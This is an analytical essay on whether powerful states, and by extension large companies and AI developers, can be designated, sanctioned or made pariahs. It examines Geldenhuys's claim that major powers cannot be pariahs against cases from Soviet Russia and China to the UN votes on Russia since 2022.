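# Whether Powerful States, Large Companies and Leading AI Developers Can Be Made Pariahs or Excluded

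## What it means to designate, sanction, exclude or make a pariah

In international politics, a pariah is a state that other states treat as an outcast because of its conduct. The usual examples are South Africa under apartheid, Libya under Muammar Gaddafi and North Korea. All three were weak or middling powers, and some scholars think this is not a coincidence. The South African political scientist Deon Geldenhuys, in a chapter of *US-South Africa Relations and the "Pariah" States* by Mills, Callahan and colleagues (1997), wrote that no pariah is a major power, because a major power is too important in world politics and the world economy for others to ostracize.

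People who dispute this have more possible counterexamples than they had in 1997. Western governments have tried to isolate Russia since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Several governments have shut large technology companies out of their telecoms networks. In 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which is a finding that a supplier's product could endanger government systems. Anthropic is one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Whether any of these cases is a counterexample depends on what "pariah" means. Being on a list, being under sanctions, having no seat in an organisation and having a bad reputation are different things, and an actor can experience one without the others.

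### The terms, with a case of each

A designation is a formal act by which an authority puts a named actor on a list with legal consequences. For example, when the State Department adds a country to the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, US law restricts foreign aid to it, bans arms sales, tightens controls on exports with military uses and imposes some other economic penalties.

A sanction is a restriction on trade, finance, travel or other dealings. One party, the sender, imposes it on another, the target, to punish it or change its conduct. Designations often bring sanctions, but a sender can also impose sanctions without keeping a list.

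Exclusion is broader and means that an actor has no access to a particular body, market or relationship, whatever the reason. A state that never met the entry conditions is as excluded as one that broke the rules. *Setting Boundaries* (Saunders, 2006), a study of the American term "rogue state", points out that a club needs membership criteria before it can exclude anybody.

Stigma is the shared judgement that an actor is disreputable, and it requires no legal act. The political scientist Rebecca Adler-Nissen argues that international society is built partly by stigmatising states that break its norms.

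A pariah is an actor that a wide group treats as an outcast because of its conduct, so that others draw disapproval just for dealing with it. This disapproval of its trading partners distinguishes a pariah from the many states that are merely unpopular.

Syria in the 1990s shows that an actor can be on a list without being an outcast. It had been on the US terrorism list since 1979, yet President Clinton invited it to his October 1995 reception for the fiftieth anniversary of the United Nations. Geldenhuys recounts that Clinton invited all 185 member states except eight: Burma, Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Somalia, the last only because it had no government to invite. The case isn't entirely clear-cut, because the United States reacted fiercely when South Africa proposed to sell arms to Damascus in January 1997. But the objection came mainly from Washington, and it was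 to the arms sale rather than to contact with Syria.

Israel and Taiwan in the late 1970s were in the opposite position. Harkavy (1981), in *Pariah states and nuclear proliferation*, named them along with South Africa as the states that fitted the description "pariah" best. Most governments had no embassy in Taipei, and UN forums censured Israel constantly, but neither country stood on a UN or US list of offenders, and the United States sold arms to both. Saunders notes that "pariah" in those years described a condition in which certain states found themselves, and that no government was pursuing a policy of designating them as outcasts. (Taiwan is an awkward member of the group in any case. Other governments objected to its claim to represent China more than to anything it had done.)

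A state can be excluded from a single body and still have diplomatic relations with most countries, as Palestine does. Palestine has been a non-member observer state at the UN since 2012, so it can draft and submit motions but cannot vote. Full membership requires a recommendation from the Security Council, and the United States vetoed one in 2024. Harvard International Review's *Taliban Sovereignty* counted 139 countries that have diplomatic relations with Palestine, roughly 72 percent of the UN's members, and several Western governments have recognised it since.

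In the 1990s Libya was designated, sanctioned, excluded and treated as a pariah all at once. The United States listed it as a sponsor of terrorism. In March 1992 the Security Council ordered every state to apply aviation, diplomatic and arms sanctions over the bombing of two airliners, including Pan Am Flight 103 above Lockerbie, and in 1993 it added a freeze on Libyan funds. Clinton left Libya off his guest list. *From Pariah to Phoenix* (Clary, 2014), a dissertation on how outcast states repair their reputations, treats Libya as one of three classic pariahs.

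### Conduct or isolation

Scholars disagree about whether a pariah is a state that has done something or a state to which something has happened.

Geldenhuys defines a pariah by its conduct, as a country whose behaviour at home or abroad "seriously offends the world community or at least a significant group of states". He lists five offences typical of the years after the Cold War: the absence of Western-style democracy, the promotion of radical ideologies, the possession of weapons of mass destruction, involvement in terrorism, and military aggression. He expected state involvement in drug trafficking to become the sixth. Punishment by other countries is also part of his account, but it follows from the offence. Ari Weiss's 2012 test, which Clary adopts, keeps this order but is stricter about the punishment. The state must have violated a norm of its regional or international community,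 and that same community must have formally rebuked it by condemnation, censure, sanctions or the like.

Harkavy mostly defines pariahs by their predicament rather than their conduct. They are isolated small states without "assured and credible outside security support", which can't use the ordinary mechanisms of the balance of power and so begin to think about nuclear weapons. Later writers quote as his definition a sentence in the same article about conduct out of line with international norms, but his argument depends on the predicament. Ian Bellany, in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2007), goes furthest in this direction, defining a pariah without reference to wrongdoing as a state that lacks any significant soft power, meaning the ability to influence others without inducements. *The Penguin Dictionary of International Relations* (1998) falls between the two approaches.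 Its pariahs suffer diplomatic isolation and widespread moral opprobrium because of their political systems, ideology, leadership or general behaviour. These causes are so broad that almost any objection would qualify, so in practice the definition rests on isolation.

The choice of definition rarely matters for small states, because those that offend tend to be isolated as well. For large states, it nearly determines whether they can be pariahs at all. In Geldenhuys's view, China's status kept it out of the league of outcasts, however appalling its human rights record. The China he describes was a pariah if conduct alone makes one, even though other states declined to treat it that way. If isolation is the test, China was nowhere near being a pariah, and the claim that major powers cannot be pariahs is close to true by definition, because a state with no allies and no influence is not much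 of a major power. Clary concedes that some states with human rights records that would qualify them escape the label because they matter to somebody for security or economic reasons. A workable definition therefore has to include both the outcast treatment and the conduct that prompts it, and leave open who can receive that treatment.

### No authority confers the status

No treaty defines a pariah state, and no court or organisation can declare one. Geldenhuys calls the UN the major institution for condemning a state to "pariahhood", which seems fair as a description of political effect. The Security Council, however, adopts a set of measures. Article 41 of the UN Charter lets it call on states to interrupt economic relations and rail, sea, air, postal and radio links, and to sever diplomatic relations, but contains no category of outcast for it to apply.

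The vocabulary is correspondingly loose. Clary collects "pariah", "deviant", "outcast", "outlaw", "rogue" and "renegade" from the literature, and observes that policymakers and journalists use such words almost interchangeably. "Rogue state" had the strongest claim to official standing because it was the working language of US policy in the 1990s. Saunders found it once in the Congressional Record for 1987 and 77 times in 1999. But its use depended on who was speaking for the government, which would not be true of a legal status. The State Department replaced it with "states of concern" in June 2000, and the Bush administration brought it back within months. European governments had never accepted the term, and a former French ambassador remarked in 1995 that French political vocabulary had no equivalent.

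Specific designations have criteria, a responsible official and a date, so they are much easier to verify than pariah status. That may be why people so often treat a designation as proof of pariah status.

### How one exclusion differs from another

*Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro 2011) gives the most systematic account of how exclusion enforces rules. It defines outcasting as "denying the disobedient the benefits of social cooperation and membership", without physical force. It sorts the outcasting regimes of international law by five features: whether participation is compulsory, whether some body must first rule on the violation, whether the excluded party loses the same kind of benefit that it denied to others, whether the response must be proportional, and whether only the injured party may act. The scheme covers legal regimes, but with some stretching it also fits exclusions that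 involve little law. Applying it this way requires knowing six things about each case.

**Who imposes it.** The sender may be an international body, a single government, a company or a professional association. Often one body makes the decision and others carry it out. The UN Security Council, for example, has no customs officers to block trade, so it directs UN member states to cut ties with the target.

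Sanctions differ in **how many states join**. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace, the Security Council can require all member states to take part. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), only the state that brought and won the complaint may retaliate, and it may choose not to. Even when measures are compulsory, states don't always comply. Saunders describes how France and Russia deliberately broke the ban on flights into Iraq in 2000 without waiting for UN authorisation.

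**Which dealings it covers.** A state that loses a WTO case and refuses to comply forfeits some trade protection, up to an amount that the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body sets, and keeps everything else. In an even narrower example from Hathaway and Shapiro, French authorities sent an American airliner back from Paris to London in 1978 because they thought a change of planes in London breached an air service agreement. The US Civil Aeronautics Board responded by making French airlines file their flight schedules, and neither country became an outcast. Libya, by comparison, lost air links, arms supplies, diplomatic contacts and access to its money.

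In secondary exclusion, the sender also punishes outsiders for dealing with the target. In 1996 the US Congress passed the Helms-Burton Act and the Iran-Libya Sanctions Act, which allowed the US government to penalise foreign companies that invested in Cuba, Iran or Libya. The European Union treated this as a trade dispute, and Saunders records that Clinton eventually waived the penalties on third countries. Secondary exclusion is the closest legal equivalent to pariah status, because it penalises outsiders merely for dealing with the target. Its use is also a sign that stigma alone was not enough to deter outsiders, since Congress would not have needed to threaten European firms if they had already thought investment in Iran disgraceful.

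**How long it lasts.** Some measures expire or come up for renewal, and others run until somebody acts to remove them.

Sanctions and designations can be lifted by whoever imposed them, but nobody has the power to repeal stigma. The Security Council told Libya that sanctions would stay until the Council decided that it had complied. The Council lifted them in September 2003, after Libya had surrendered the two Lockerbie suspects for trial. The United States kept Libya on its terrorism list until June 2006, so for almost three years most of the world could lawfully trade with a designated sponsor of terrorism. Libya's economy grew quickly in that period, though rising oil prices presumably had a good deal to do with that. In 2014 Clary still classed North Korea as a pariah, after examining four attempts it had made between 1972 and 2009 to improve its reputation.

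### What senders want, and what they get

What a target must do to end its isolation depends on what the sender wants. Geldenhuys distinguishes three aims. In policy-directed isolation, outsiders want the target to drop a particular action, as they wanted Serbia to end its involvement in the Bosnian war, and the government's survival is not at issue. In government-directed isolation, they want the resignation of the people in charge, whom they consider too repressive to reform themselves. He put the pressure on Nigeria's military rulers in this class. In regime-directed isolation, they want to change the state's norms, values and authority structures, as the United States did in Cuba. A change of regime includes a change of government, but a government can fall without the regime changing. He would expect, plausibly, that a target will give in more readily over a policy than over its own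 existence.

Arguments about powerful actors often run together three questions that have separate answers.

Others can almost always label the actor. Noam Chomsky called the United States a pariah state in 2003 over the Iraq war, with no consequences for him or Washington. Large majorities in the UN General Assembly have repeatedly condemned Russia since 2022, which carries far more weight, but the 2026 article that reviews those votes is titled *Why Institutional Isolation Fails*.

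Enforcing the label requires enough senders willing to give up their own dealings with the target, and a target with something to lose. Hathaway and Shapiro say that one limit of outcasting is that it favours the powerful over the weak. Most of the dispute about major powers is about enforcement, although participants often cite evidence about labels or results.

Enforcement does not always change what the target does. Libya handed over the suspects after seven years of UN sanctions, and it is reasonable to think the sanctions contributed. But when Geldenhuys wrote, Fidel Castro was still in office after some thirty-five years of a US embargo on Cuba, which the United States was trying to compel other countries to join. The difference fits Geldenhuys's expectation about which demands targets resist, since the demands on Libya concerned policy and the demand on Cuba concerned the regime. A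 simpler explanation also fits, which is that nearly every state took part in the sanctions against Libya, while hardly any followed the United States against Cuba.

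## The argument that a major power cannot be a pariah

Nearly every state took part in the UN sanctions against Libya. It is doubtful that so many would ever act together against a country like China or the United States, and scholars who think they never would are relying on an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. A state is a pariah only if other states isolate or punish it.
2. Other states do that only when they can bear the cost and are willing to.
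3. A major power carries so much weight in trade, finance and security that the cost of isolating it is prohibitive.
4. So no major power is a pariah.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. That a pariah must suffer isolation or punishment is a fairly safe assumption. It is also close to common sense that isolating a state requires other states willing to accept losses to do it, although this leaves out states that isolate themselves.

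Most of the dispute is about whether excluding a major power would harm the senders more than they would accept. That depends on what they cut off. Withholding an embassy or a seat in an organisation does them little harm even when the target is enormous, while ending all trade with it might cause a recession at home. The harm also depends on how much they dealt with the target beforehand, because a country that never sold it anything has no exports to lose. Governments at war also accept losses that they would refuse in peacetime.

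"Major power" also needs a measure that doesn't depend on whether a state can be isolated. If it just means a state too important to isolate, the third premise is true only by definition. Usable measures include population, industrial output, the size of the armed forces and a permanent seat on the council of the League of Nations or the UN, though they sometimes classify the same state differently.

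### What Geldenhuys wrote

The numbered premises are a reconstruction. Geldenhuys himself wrote three sentences on the matter in his chapter for Mills and colleagues. After defining pariahs and listing their typical offences, he adds four features unrelated to their conduct. Several are weak nation-states, whose people identify little with the state. None is a major power in global terms, with enough weight to be "virtually untouchable", and he remarks in parentheses that major-power status protects China. Pariahs also tend to develop a siege mentality, which may lead them into expensive arms programmes. Finally, they are inclined to resent the West and the world order it built.

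Geldenhuys's definition of a pariah contains no condition about size. His remark about major powers comes later, in a list of things he noticed about his cases. It is no more part of the definition than the siege mentality, which nobody would treat as a requirement for being an outcast. Popular accounts of the chapter often give a stronger version, in which major powers cannot be pariahs by definition because nobody can isolate them, harm them or bring them into compliance. These accounts also add the claim about compliance, which is missing from his remark.

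Geldenhuys plainly meant that China's weight deterred other governments, which is a claim about causes and might be wrong. His wording, that no pariah "can be regarded" as a major power, sounds like a statement about what is possible, so it is easy to misread the claim as true by definition. A large, rich, well-armed country that nearly everybody had cut off would refute the claim if it is a generalisation. It would not refute a definition, since one could answer that the country isn't really a pariah or is no longer a major power. The definitional version is therefore safe from every counterexample, but it is also useless for prediction. Other governments could still have imposed sanctions on China under that definition, and only the name for them would have been different.

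This generalisation rests on a narrow sample, the nine outcasts covered in the chapter. Seven come from Clinton's list of uninvited states, and Geldenhuys added Nigeria and Yugoslavia because the Americans tended to regard them as outcasts too. A sample based on American views of who was an outcast could not have included the United States, and was unlikely to include any country the United States needed.

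Geldenhuys's earlier work, *Isolated States*, has a similar limit because none of the four states it compared, Taiwan, Israel, Chile and South Africa, was a major power. It measured their enforced isolation by such things as membership of international organisations, official visits and international censure. South African scholars' interest in pariahs had begun with their own country. Geldenhuys, Vale and Cronje (1977) wrote in the *SAIIA International Affairs Bulletin*, a journal of the South African Institute of International Affairs, about the standing of South Africa and Rhodesia. That was a sensible place to start, but it meant that the literature came to focus on middling states.

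The American columnist Charles Krauthammer had called pariah states "relatively small, peripheral and backward", which Geldenhuys thought an exaggeration. He wrote that the description perhaps fitted Burma and Sudan, but that Iran and Nigeria were regional powers and the other five fell somewhere in between. His claim that a major power cannot be a pariah therefore concerns only the most powerful states, and there are very few of those to observe.

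### Harkavy's small states

In *Pariah states and nuclear proliferation*, Harkavy's concept of a pariah is a small state without a reliable protector. His examples are Israel, Taiwan and South Africa, with South Korea as a weaker fit and Pakistan and Chile as candidates. Pakistan had more than 80 million people at the time, so "small" must mean small relative to a state's enemies.

The restriction suits his subject, the appeal of the bomb as an "equalizer" to states that nobody will defend. A superpower does not have this problem, because it already has nuclear weapons and other states come to it for protection.

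Soviet Russia and Maoist China are therefore not counterexamples to Harkavy's argument, because his definition excluded countries of that kind. Critics can object only that the definition is too narrow for other purposes. He treated the pariah state as largely a new phenomenon with only rough historical precedents, perhaps partly because the most prominent outcasts of the previous sixty years had been large and so fell outside his definition.

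### Excluded powers from 1919 to 1971

Geldenhuys offers a scale for judging pariah states. A first-order, or global, pariah is one that the UN has condemned and punished. A second-order pariah is at odds with its region, and a third-order pariah is in serious conflict with only a handful of states, typically including a great power. He applied the scale to the 1990s, but it also works for earlier decades if the League of Nations replaces the UN.

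Soviet Russia was treated as a pariah, and the stated reason was its conduct. After the Bolsheviks seized power in November 1917, they made a separate peace with Germany, repudiated the tsar's foreign debts and called for revolution in the countries that had lent the money. The Allies sent troops, blockaded Russian ports and left the new government out of the Paris Peace Conference. In August 1920 the US Secretary of State, Bainbridge Colby, said the United States could not recognise rulers who rejected the principles of good faith on which relations between states depended.

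Soviet Russia had well over 100 million people and an army of several million. It also had very little to sell, since its large-scale industry produced about a fifth as much in 1921 as in 1913. Other countries lost little trade by shunning it, but their governments still began to give up quite soon. The Allies lifted their blockade in January 1920. A month later the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, told Parliament that force had failed to restore Russia to sanity and that trade might do better. Britain signed a trade agreement with Russia in 1921. Britain, Italy and France recognised the Soviet government in 1924, and Japan did so in 1925.

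The United States was then the only great power still refusing to recognise the Soviet government, and it did not do so until November 1933. But Washington had removed most restrictions on trade in 1920, and American companies, including Ford, later helped build Soviet factories. By the time President Roosevelt granted recognition, exporters wanted customers during the Depression and both governments were worried about Japan. In Geldenhuys's terms, Soviet Russia had gone from something like a global pariah to a third-order one in about seven years. This fits his claim fairly well, because Soviet Russia was most isolated when its economy was weakest. It also shows that a rich country could refuse to recognise a very large one for sixteen years with little harm to itself.

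The victors of the First World War kept Germany out of the League of Nations at its founding. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and made Germany accept responsibility for the losses of the war. Germany was also excluded from the Olympic Games of 1920 and 1924, and the International Research Council, an association of scientific academies founded in 1919, barred German members until 1926. French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial district, in 1923.

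Whether Germany was a major power in these years depends on the measure, since it had the army of a small state but one of the world's largest industrial economies. A defender of Geldenhuys could reasonably argue on military grounds that Germany was no longer a major power after its defeat. But its industry better explains how the exclusion ended. The Allies could not collect reparations from a ruined Germany, and Europe could not easily recover without German trade, so the Dawes Plan of 1924 brought in American loans. After Germany accepted its western borders in the Locarno treaties of 1925, the League admitted it in September 1926 and gave it a permanent seat on the Council. Brazil, which had wanted a permanent seat for itself, gave notice that it was leaving the League.

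Germany and Soviet Russia had also helped each other. At Rapallo in April 1922 they renounced their financial claims on each other and restored diplomatic relations. Their armies also cooperated in secret. Geldenhuys notes that pariahs may form a "gang of rogues", which he compares with the "lonely hearts club" of South Africa, Israel, Taiwan and Chile. Such ties are worth a good deal more when the pariahs are large countries.

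The Soviet Union was undoubtedly a major power by 1939, and it had held a permanent seat on the League of Nations Council since joining in 1934. It invaded Finland on 30 November 1939. Two weeks later the League, which had members worldwide, named it an aggressor and expelled it, the only expulsion in the League's history. This looks like first-order status on Geldenhuys's scale.

Expelling the Soviet Union from the League of Nations required very little sacrifice from the states that did it. Only seven of the fifteen Council members voted for expulsion, and the rest abstained or were absent. Japan, Germany and Italy had already left the League, and it had little to withhold from a state it expelled. The League asked its members to help Finland but ordered no embargo. The United States discouraged its companies from selling aircraft and related materials to the Soviet Union, while Germany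 signed a large trade agreement with it in February 1940. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Churchill promised help the same evening. In 1945 the Soviet Union became a founding member of the UN, with a permanent seat on the Security Council.

If expulsion and formal condemnation are enough to make a state a pariah, the Soviet Union's expulsion over its attack on Finland disproves Geldenhuys's generalisation that a major power cannot be one. If a pariah is a state that others stop dealing with, the case supports him, because Britain needed the Red Army far more than it wanted to punish the attack.

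**The People's Republic of China** is the most difficult case for Geldenhuys. The Communists won the civil war in 1949, but the defeated government kept China's seat at the UN after withdrawing to Taiwan. In February 1951 the General Assembly found by 44 votes to 7 that Beijing had engaged in aggression in Korea, and in May it recommended that members stop sending arms, oil and other strategic goods to China. The United States banned nearly all trade with the country for two decades. Beijing did not take the UN seat until October 1971.

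China had around half a billion people in 1951, and its army had just driven American forces out of North Korea. It was also very poor, so whether it counted as a major power again depends on the measure. It tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, and it is hard to deny that it was a major power for at least the last seven years of its exclusion from the UN.

China's isolation was far from complete. Britain recognised the new government in January 1950, and India did so at about the same time. The Soviet Union signed an alliance with China that February and supplied it with industrial equipment for ten years. Britain relaxed its controls on trade with China in 1957, over American objections, and Canada and Australia sold it large amounts of wheat from the early 1960s. France established relations in 1964. The dispute at the UN was partly about China's conduct and partly about which government represented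 the country. Many states that sided with the United States had never had much trade with the mainland to give up.

China was most isolated in the late 1960s, partly through its own actions. It had quarrelled with the Soviet Union, and during the Cultural Revolution it recalled all but one of its ambassadors. *The Politics of International Seclusion*, a study of self-isolated states, includes "great imperial powers" among the countries that have tried to seal themselves off. Power does not protect a state from this kind of isolation, because no other government has to agree to it or give anything up. Self-isolation is different from pariah status, although the two can look much the same from outside.

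Another explanation that fits all these cases is that other governments were divided over whether to isolate the target. Soviet Russia could deal with Germany, and China could turn first to the Soviet Union and later to a growing number of Western governments that disagreed with Washington. This division is hard to separate from the target's size, because a large state is valuable as an ally or a customer, which gives other governments a reason not to isolate it. But division can also protect small states, as the Soviet Union protected Cuba, so size can't be the full explanation.

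### China after 1989

Geldenhuys's own example was recent when he wrote, and it was less clear-cut than his parenthesis suggests. After the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, the United States, Western European countries and Japan jointly imposed economic sanctions. The Los Angeles Times' *Crackdown Leaves China Isolated on World Scene* described a suspension of international lending that was extremely costly to China. The Soviet Union offered little comfort, since Mikhail Gorbachev tolerated more dissent than the Chinese leaders could accept. China's status may have protected it in other ways, but it did not prevent other countries from punishing it.

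It affected how long the punishment lasted and how far it went. When the article appeared, President Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, had just been in Beijing trying to repair relations. Bush kept China's normal trade terms in 1990, and international lending gradually resumed. Bans on arms sales, which cost the countries imposing them little, survived. Clinton met the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, in New York in October 1995, the same month as the reception to which he did not invite Cuba or Libya.

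Another example appears elsewhere in the volume by Mills and colleagues. In November 1996 Nelson Mandela announced that South Africa would recognise Beijing and end diplomatic relations with Taiwan. He had promised only months earlier not to do this, and some observers thought the decision inconsistent with his government's commitment to human rights. Mills calls it apparently inevitable, given the approaching transfer of Hong Kong and China's growing economic power. In 1995 Mandela had publicly attacked Nigeria's military rulers over human rights. Two decisions by one government prove little, but they are what one would expect if governments tolerate more from powerful states.

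### Whether the United States is a pariah

In 2014 Chomsky repeated his charge that the United States is a pariah state, citing its violation of international law, above all in invading Iraq. He also cited opinion polls in which only about a tenth of people around the world supported the war and, a decade later, 24 percent named the United States as the greatest threat to world peace.

One reply is that a country can be unpopular in polls without being isolated. Governments conduct foreign relations, and very few of them reduced their dealings with the United States in 2003. France and Germany opposed the Iraq war but remained American allies. In May of that year the Security Council, which had not authorised the invasion, voted 14 to 0 to recognise the United States and Britain as the occupying authorities in Iraq and to end most sanctions on the country. The General Assembly also votes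 every year against the US embargo on Cuba. In 2024 it condemned the embargo by 187 votes to 2, and American relations with those 187 countries continued as before.

Chomsky's claim does have some basis. Military aggression is on Geldenhuys's list of offences, and the invasion seriously offended a significant group of states, so the United States arguably met the part of Geldenhuys's definition that concerns conduct. Helping the United States also met with some disapproval. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack Iraq from Turkish territory, and the governments that joined the invasion faced angry voters. But other states did not punish the United States. If being a pariah doesn't require such punishment, the word means little more than a lawbreaker whom many people dislike, and a good number of powerful countries would qualify.

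More recent critics have tended to use the word "rogue". In *Foreign Affairs* in 2020, the political scientist Michael Beckley used the phrase "rogue superpower" to describe a United States that would remain very strong but lose interest in the international order it had led. By 2025 and 2026, writers were applying such language to what the US government was already doing. It had raised tariffs on allies and rivals and imposed sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court. In January 2026, US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas, and later that month President Trump threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed his demand for Greenland.

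A state is called a rogue because of how it behaves, whereas being a pariah depends on how other states treat it. Critics who call the United States a rogue superpower usually mean that it can break rules because nobody can stop it. They are objecting to its conduct, and in saying that nobody can stop it they accept most of what Geldenhuys said about major powers.

Other governments have reacted mainly by trying to depend less on the United States. At Davos in January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke of a rupture in the world order and urged middle powers to work together. Canada looked for other trading partners but continued to trade with the United States, and nobody proposed treating countries that deal with Washington as disreputable. Much of the distance between the United States and other countries has been Washington's own choice. Trump ordered withdrawal from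 dozens of international organisations that month, and no member had moved to expel the United States from them. If other countries diversified far enough, the United States could be left with fewer partners and less influence, and they might eventually be able to ostracise it without much harm to themselves, but there is little sign of that so far.

### The claim that survives

The claim that no major power can be a pariah is too strong unless it is true by definition. The League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union. The UN condemned China for aggression and kept its Communist government out for more than twenty years, and the richest democracies jointly punished China in 1989. Being powerful also does not guarantee that a country's exclusion will be short.

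In these cases, no state that was clearly a major power, economically as well as militarily, has lost most of its dealings with nearly all other states for long. Soviet Russia came closest, at a time when its industry had collapsed. Otherwise, the states trying to exclude a major power withheld things they lost little by withholding, such as recognition, a seat or arms sales, and at least one important government always found the target worth dealing with. This tendency is drawn from a handful of cases, and it could fail if enough states decided that dealing with a major power had become more dangerous than losing its trade.

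## Who has the authority to exclude a powerful state

States that decided to ostracise a major power would have to agree on what to exclude it from and which of them could make the decision binding on the others. The UN Security Council can settle both questions when the target is weak, but a major power may have a vote on the Council or enough allies to form its own group.

### Excluded from what

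Saunders distinguishes between the international system and international societies, which people often confuse. The system contains every state, so no state can be expelled from it. An international society is a smaller group of states that share certain ideas about conduct, and it can exclude other states. Several societies can exist at once with different entry rules. One based on renouncing terrorism would exclude a different set of states than one based on democratic government.

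She reaches this position by examining exclusion in the main theories of international relations. Realists, who explain politics mainly by the distribution of power, see little use in the idea. The strictest of them hold that every state is a potential rogue and that there is no society to be excluded from. The English School, a tradition associated with Hedley Bull, holds that an international society exists, but defines it by things that nearly all states accept, such as sovereignty and the exchange of ambassadors, so hardly any state is outside it. Bull noted that the United States and the Soviet Union described each other as heretics or outcasts during the Cold War but maintained diplomatic relations.

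Constructivists study how shared ideas shape what states want. Saunders thinks they have paid too little attention to whose ideas prevail, which she argues depends a lot on power. In the 1990s the United States tried to make weapons of mass destruction and support for terrorism the tests of membership. It could promote these tests even though its allies disliked them, and it could make exceptions, as it did for Pakistan.

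American power got the idea of a "rogue state" discussed abroad, but not widely accepted. Saunders counted uses of the phrase in two leading newspapers from each of four countries: the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The German papers hardly used it before 1996 and the French before 1998. By 2001 the German papers were using it more than the American ones, but often in quotation marks and often to criticise it. Saunders calls this limit on how far an idea spreads "bounded intersubjectivity". A rule can govern the states that share it without governing others, even if its promoters meant it for everybody. Many European governments preferred an international society based on multilateral institutions. That kind of society could also exclude states, as it arguably did with Iraq in 1991.

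Her evidence concerns one label, which a superpower applied to much weaker states. Those states could exploit disagreements among the great powers, but they could not set up a rival society with its own rules. A large target has a better chance of doing so. Russia and China helped found BRICS, a group of large non-Western economies, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and neither group bases membership on Western governments' views of a state's conduct.

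### The veto and the first-order pariah

Geldenhuys divides pariahs into three orders. First-order pariahs are global, second-order pariahs are regional, and third-order pariahs are in a quarrel with a handful of states. The order also determines how free outsiders are to keep dealing with the target. In the volume by Mills and colleagues, he advises that South Africa is duty bound to join measures against a first-order pariah, has a strong moral obligation to act against a second-order one, and has wide discretion with a third-order one.

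Very few states reach the first order. Of his nine cases, Geldenhuys thought that only Iraq still belonged there in 1997, and that Serbia probably had before the Dayton peace agreement of 1995. Despite decades of American effort, Cuba did not clearly belong even to the second order. He is not quite consistent about Libya, which he first gives as an example of a state that the UN has branded and then leaves out of the first order, perhaps because he thought its sanctions too mild.

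The veto can block the UN punishment that first-order status requires. The General Assembly, where each state has one vote, can condemn any member and recommend that others act, but only the Security Council can order them to. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a substantive decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it by voting against. A party to a dispute is supposed to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, though the Council has long neglected this rule. The rule does not cover enforcement, so a permanent member may veto its own punishment.

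Expelling a state from the UN under Article 6, or suspending it under Article 5, meets the same obstacle, because the Assembly can do either only on the Council's recommendation. All five permanent members would have to ratify a Charter amendment to remove the veto.

Geldenhuys attributes China's safety to its weight and does not mention the veto, which is a separate protection. The Security Council could legally make Germany or Japan a first-order pariah because neither has a veto, even though both have larger economies than Britain or France. The veto gives Britain and France almost complete protection from that status, which their size alone might not.

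The veto does not block every route to exclusion. In October 1974 France, Britain and the United States vetoed South Africa's expulsion from the UN. The General Assembly then refused to let the South African delegation take part in its work, and South Africa did not return until 1994. The Assembly had used a similar route in 1971, when it voted by 76 to 35 to give China's seat to Beijing. The government in Taipei held a veto at the time, but this did not protect it because the Assembly treated the matter as a question of who represented China. The veto therefore protects a state's seat better than it protects a particular government's right to occupy it. To use this route against Russia, other states would need either a rival Russian government or some flaw in Russia's claim to the seat. Ukraine argued in December 2022 that Russia had never properly inherited the Soviet Union's seat, but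 everyone had treated the seat as Russia's for three decades, and few governments took up the argument.

Simpson (2004), in *Great Powers and Outlaw States*, traces this inequality back to the early nineteenth century. Since then, international law has treated sovereign states as equal in principle, with two kinds of exception. Great powers have had legal privileges that other states lack, which Simpson calls legalised hegemony. Outlaw states have had fewer rights than others because of their internal character or behaviour, which he calls anti-pluralism. The veto is the clearest modern privilege, and the UN's supervision of Iraqi weapons after 1991 is a good example of reduced rights.

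Great powers largely decide which states are outlaws, so they are unlikely to choose themselves. Germany did go from great power to outlaw in 1919 and again in 1945, but both times it had just lost a world war. Russia's case since 2022 is different. A large majority of states have condemned it as an aggressor, yet it has kept every privilege of a great power under the UN Charter.

### The votes on Russia

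On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, eleven members of the Security Council voted for a draft resolution deploring the attack. China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, and Russia vetoed it. Russia held the Council's rotating presidency that month, so its ambassador chaired the meeting. Two days later the Council sent the matter to the General Assembly by a procedural vote, which cannot be vetoed.

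The main Assembly votes since then have gone as follows.

| Date | What the resolution did | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2022 | Deplored the aggression and demanded withdrawal | 141 | 5 | 35 |
| 7 April 2022 | Suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council | 93 | 24 | 58 |
| 12 October 2022 | Rejected the annexation of four Ukrainian regions | 143 | 5 | 35 |
| 14 November 2022 | Called for Russia to pay reparations | 94 | 14 | 73 |
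| 23 February 2023 | Repeated the demand for withdrawal | 141 | 7 | 32 |
| 24 February 2025 | Supported a just peace, in a Ukrainian and European text | 93 | 18 | 65 |

In the first year of the war, the size of the majority depended heavily on what the resolution would do. About 140 states voted to condemn Russia, but roughly a third of them withheld their support when a resolution took something away from Russia or proposed to make it pay. China abstained on the condemnation in March and voted against the suspension in April. Fewer than half the UN's members supported the suspension, but it passed because it needed only two-thirds of the votes for or against, excluding abstentions. Some of the states that abstained said they wanted an investigation to finish first, so fear of Russia was not the only reason.

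*Why Institutional Isolation Fails* explains Russia's position by contrasting the formal equality of states in the Assembly with their inequality outside it. It distinguishes institutional isolation, meaning condemnation or exclusion by international bodies, from "geopolitical insulation", a state's ability to shield itself through other partners and its own resources. China, India and much of Africa gave Russia that insulation. The distinction is useful, but the article argues for it in general terms, without vote counts or trade figures. The Assembly's vote counts suggest that power also affects what happens inside it, because states were more willing to condemn Russia than to exclude it.

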